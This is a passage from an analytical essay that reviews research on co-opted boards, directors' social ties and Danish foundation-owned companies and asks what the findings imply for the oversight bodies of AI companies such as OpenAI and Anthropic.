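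The conventional measure of independence explained little about dismissals or pay. Oversight tended to be weak where independent directors had joined under the current chief executive, and strong where they had joined earlier. If this is right, rules on financial ties miss much of what affects oversight, because a director with no such ties may still feel some loyalty to the chief executive they joined under.

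### Does co-option cause weak oversight?

Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as industry or long-standing culture. They also checked whether co-option was only a stand-in for the chief executive's tenure, since the two rise together. After they removed the part of co-option that tenure explains, most results held, but the dismissal result lost its statistical significance in one demanding version of the test.

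Their best evidence comes from rules the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted in 2002, which required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly complied by adding directors, all of whom were by definition co-opted. The rules were meant to make boards more independent, but they raised co-option at these companies, for reasons that had little to do with their chief executives' power.

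The researchers compared these companies with others that had already complied. Higher co-option was still associated with higher pay, and the statistical evidence was strong. It also still weakened the link between poor returns and dismissal, but the evidence for that was marginal. The researchers found no reliable effect on spending. Other reforms took effect at about the same time, so the researchers had to subtract their effects, which works only if those reforms affected both groups of companies in the same way.

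The dismissal figures have another weakness. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so the study counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out, though some of them must have left by choice.

The date a director joined is also a rough guide to who chose them. When American companies disclose who suggested a new director, they name search firms and sitting directors more often than the chief executive. Co-option is almost useless as a measure at a company whose founder is still in charge. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began, so Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all count as co-opted, even though the trustees elected them. The measure can show that a board has changed under a chief executive, but at Anthropic it matters more who made the changes.

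### When a friendly board might help

Later researchers have applied the same fraction to other decisions. In the working paper *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2024) found that companies hold more cash as co-option rises. They call this opportunistic because spare cash gives managers freedom. Holding more cash could also be prudent at a company with uncertain income.

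*The bright side of co-opted boards* reaches a more favorable conclusion, that co-opted boards promote innovation. Research projects often fail, and managers may not attempt them if they fear losing their jobs over a failure. A sympathetic board reduces that fear.

The favourable and unfavourable findings may well describe the same effect. A chief executive who is hard to dismiss is freer to take risks, and some of those risks will be good for the company. The effect is harder to judge at an AI company because it depends heavily on what the chief executive wants to do with the extra freedom. A secure chief executive could delay a profitable model for safety testing without fearing that angry investors would persuade the board to dismiss them, but could also ignore warnings from a safety committee.

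### Social ties

Appointment dates don't show whether a director and a chief executive were already friends. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, tried to measure such friendships directly. Directors normally count as independent if they have no financial or family ties to the chief executive or the company. Hwang and Kim also required them to have no social ties to the chief executive.

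Of the boards studied, 87% were independent by the normal definition, but only 62% were when social ties were also considered. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less than those that passed only the first, and linked pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

As with co-option, the direction of cause is uncertain. A chief executive powerful enough to fill a board with friends might also get a generous contract from strangers. Friends may also set higher pay because they know better what the chief executive is worth, although this wouldn't easily explain why they are slower to dismiss one who performs badly.

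Some connections seem to be valuable to a company. *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex* (Engelberg, Gao and Parsons, 2012) found that chief executives' pay was about $17,000 higher with each additional connection to an executive or director at another company. The premium was unrelated to several measures of how well companies were governed, so the paper concluded that companies were probably paying for useful contacts. But those contacts were outside the company. A chief executive's friendship with the people who set his pay creates an obvious conflict, even though a friendship with a regulator or a supplier may help the business.

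Hwang and Kim's test detects a risk of capture but would miss most insularity. It measures ties between directors and the chief executive, so a board whose members had all known each other for years could pass if none of them knew the chief executive. Some of Anthropic's first trustees came from one small community, but this test would measure only how well they knew the Amodeis.

### Danish foundations that own companies

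The American studies concern boards that shareholders elect. The best evidence on self-perpetuating bodies comes from Denmark, where nonprofit foundations control a quarter of the hundred largest companies. A founder typically gives the company to a foundation at the end of his life and chooses the foundation's first directors, who then choose their successors. Carlsberg is an exception because an academy chooses its foundation's directors.

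Earlier studies had found these companies roughly as profitable as others, although standard economic theory predicts that they should do badly. Nobody can vote the foundation's directors out, and they earn a fixed fee, about $13,000 a year on average, regardless of the company's profit. Their average age is 64, so probably few of them are trying to impress a future employer.

Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, looked for an explanation in the distance between a foundation's board and the managers of its company. An earlier version of their work, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, gave this idea the name "managerial distance". The 2018 version covers 110 companies between 2003 and 2008 and uses an index of six yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes:

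- Do no more than two people sit on both boards?
- Do private outside investors own some of the company?
- Do any of the company's shares trade on a stock exchange?
- Does the foundation own more than one company?
- Does the foundation have a different address from the company?
- Does its charter state a general charitable purpose?

A company can't get both points for outside investors, so the highest possible score is five. Hansmann and Thomsen expected foundations with high scores to judge their companies more objectively, much as an outside owner would.

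Each additional point in a company's score was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average return was 5%. The odds of replacing the chief executive were also about 1.6 times higher for each point, and there was some sign that this difference was greatest when profits were poor. Coles and colleagues found roughly the reverse on co-opted boards.

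Profitable companies might be better able to afford a separate office for the foundation or to attract outside investors. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that founders' families and friendships seem to have shaped most of these boards, and that until recently few people in Denmark thought the design affected profits. They also calculated the index for 84 of the companies as of 1998. Those scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, whereas profits in 1998 did not predict high scores later.

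These arguments are reasonable but not conclusive. Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge that a single year's profits can be misleading. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the effect of the index disappeared. That test may be unfair, because foundations rarely changed their arrangements during the five years. Still, the finding rests on differences between companies, and no index can capture all of those.

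### How much should two boards overlap?

The question about shared directors is the most relevant to OpenAI. In Denmark, companies earned 6.4% on their assets if no more than two people sat on both the foundation's board and the company's, and 3.8% otherwise. Hansmann and Thomsen warn against reading this difference as the effect of removing a director or two, since foundations with separate boards also tend to differ in other ways.

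Returns were highest where some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. On a typical foundation board of six, that means one or two people. Returns were below average where the overlap was larger and where there was none. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared members keep a foundation informed without leaving its board to supervise itself. Only about 7% of the companies, or roughly eight, had no overlap, so the evidence against complete separation is fairly weak.

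Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors, or 82%, also sit on the company's board. To get down to a quarter, it could have only two overlapping directors. The Danish figures support OpenAI's argument that some overlap is useful, but they don't support this much. Heavy overlap was also common in Denmark, where 39% of the companies had completely overlapping boards. That doesn't show the arrangement is a good one, and Danish guidance has since come to discourage it.

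Companies did worse, other things being equal, if their foundation had its own full-time chief executive. Hansmann and Thomsen think such a person may come to identify with the company and persuade the foundation's board to do the same. The OpenAI Foundation's critics want it to have more capacity for oversight, but this finding suggests that the effect of adding staff depends partly on whom they work with most closely.

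### Foundation owners in other countries

Denmark is small, and its foundations may benefit from unusually high trust or close supervision. A newer study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), uses data from more than 40 countries. It matches foundation-controlled listed companies with others of similar size in the same industry, for a sample of 296 companies between 2001 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. They also seem to have cut fewer jobs during the financial crisis, although the evidence for this is weaker.

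Schröder and Thomsen don't claim that foundations are better owners in general. Founders are more likely to give a foundation a thriving company than a failing one, so some of these companies may have had an advantage from the start. They reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that few founders could foresee profits that far ahead. This is a fair point about foresight, but a strong brand or valuable patents can help a company for a long time. Several company-owning foundations, including Carlsberg's, also funded the research. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but it would be good to see researchers with other funders replicate them.

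Among foundation-owned companies, those with listed shares had returns about 3.4 percentage points lower than unlisted ones. This conflicts with the Danish index, which gives companies a point for being listed. Schröder and Thomsen suspect that outside shareholders push companies to think in the short term. The disagreement matters for OpenAI, which may list its shares, but the two studies used different samples and neither can settle it.

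Other work by Thomsen shows that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often than other companies, borrow less and survive longer. The low turnover could mean that directors are patient or that they avoid confrontation. The difference may not matter much for a brewery as long as it survives, but it matters for an oversight body, which fails at its job if it never confronts anyone.

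### From profits to a public purpose

Almost every result so far concerns profit, pay or the dismissal of a chief executive. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a review of the research, questions whether profitability should be the only measure of performance even for ordinary companies. AI oversight bodies are supposed to protect users or humanity in general, sometimes at the expense of profit. A board that quickly fires a chief executive when the share price falls could serve shareholders very well while putting everyone else in danger.

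The closest evidence on whether companies serve a public purpose comes from environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, which rate companies on matters such as emissions and the treatment of workers. Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) found that listed companies owned by foundations scored higher than similar companies with other owners. The difference was about eight points, according to *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, an IE University article by one of the researchers. In *an earlier version* of the study, foundation-owned companies scored higher than family firms but about the same as companies with ordinary investors, so the size of the advantage seems to depend on the method. A good ESG score also doesn't show that a board would stop a dangerous product.

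The finding about distance from managers probably applies to AI oversight bodies better than the finding about profit. People who depend on a chief executive, or owe their seats to one, are likely to find it harder to challenge that person, whether over a weak quarter or an unsafe model. But distance does not determine what directors will want. The Danish index gives a point for a charitable purpose because profits pay for the charity, so the directors have a reason to maximise them. The OpenAI Foundation also gives money away and owns a large stake in the company. If its board became more separate from the company, it might guard safety more strictly, or it might press for higher profits to fund its grants.

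Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that foundation directors are motivated by loyalty to the founder, whose life's work they have inherited. In Denmark the founder is usually long dead, but founders run Anthropic and OpenAI, so a director there who identifies strongly with them may defer to the people the board is supposed to check. Loyalty to a written purpose might work instead, but the Danish data can't be used to test that.

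These studies also measure performance over many ordinary years, while an AI oversight body may matter most during a short crisis. Denmark's savings banks are a better comparison. A 1988 law let them become listed companies controlled by foundations, and required a majority of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. Parliament dropped the overlap requirement in 2011, after seeing early results of Hansmann and Thomsen's research. Many banks without foundations failed in the same crisis, so the overlap was not the only cause. But this is the only case in the research where self-perpetuating boards had to restrain a company from taking dangerous risks, and several of them failed to do so.

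None of these studies compares the four routes to a seat. The American studies concern the chief executive's influence over boards that shareholders elect, and the Danish study compares foundations that nearly all choose their own directors. The Danish study offers some evidence about how a self-perpetuating body should be set up, but not about whether a university or a government would choose better people. The studies also don't cover advisory panels like Axon's, whose members have no vote on the chief executive's pay or job.

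A study of AI bodies would need a different measure of success. The nearest equivalent to dismissing a chief executive after poor returns might be delaying a model after worrying test results. Researchers could compare how often bodies with different kinds of members do this, but only if companies published both the test results and the delays. OpenAI has not explained even the two delays that its safety committee is known to have requested.
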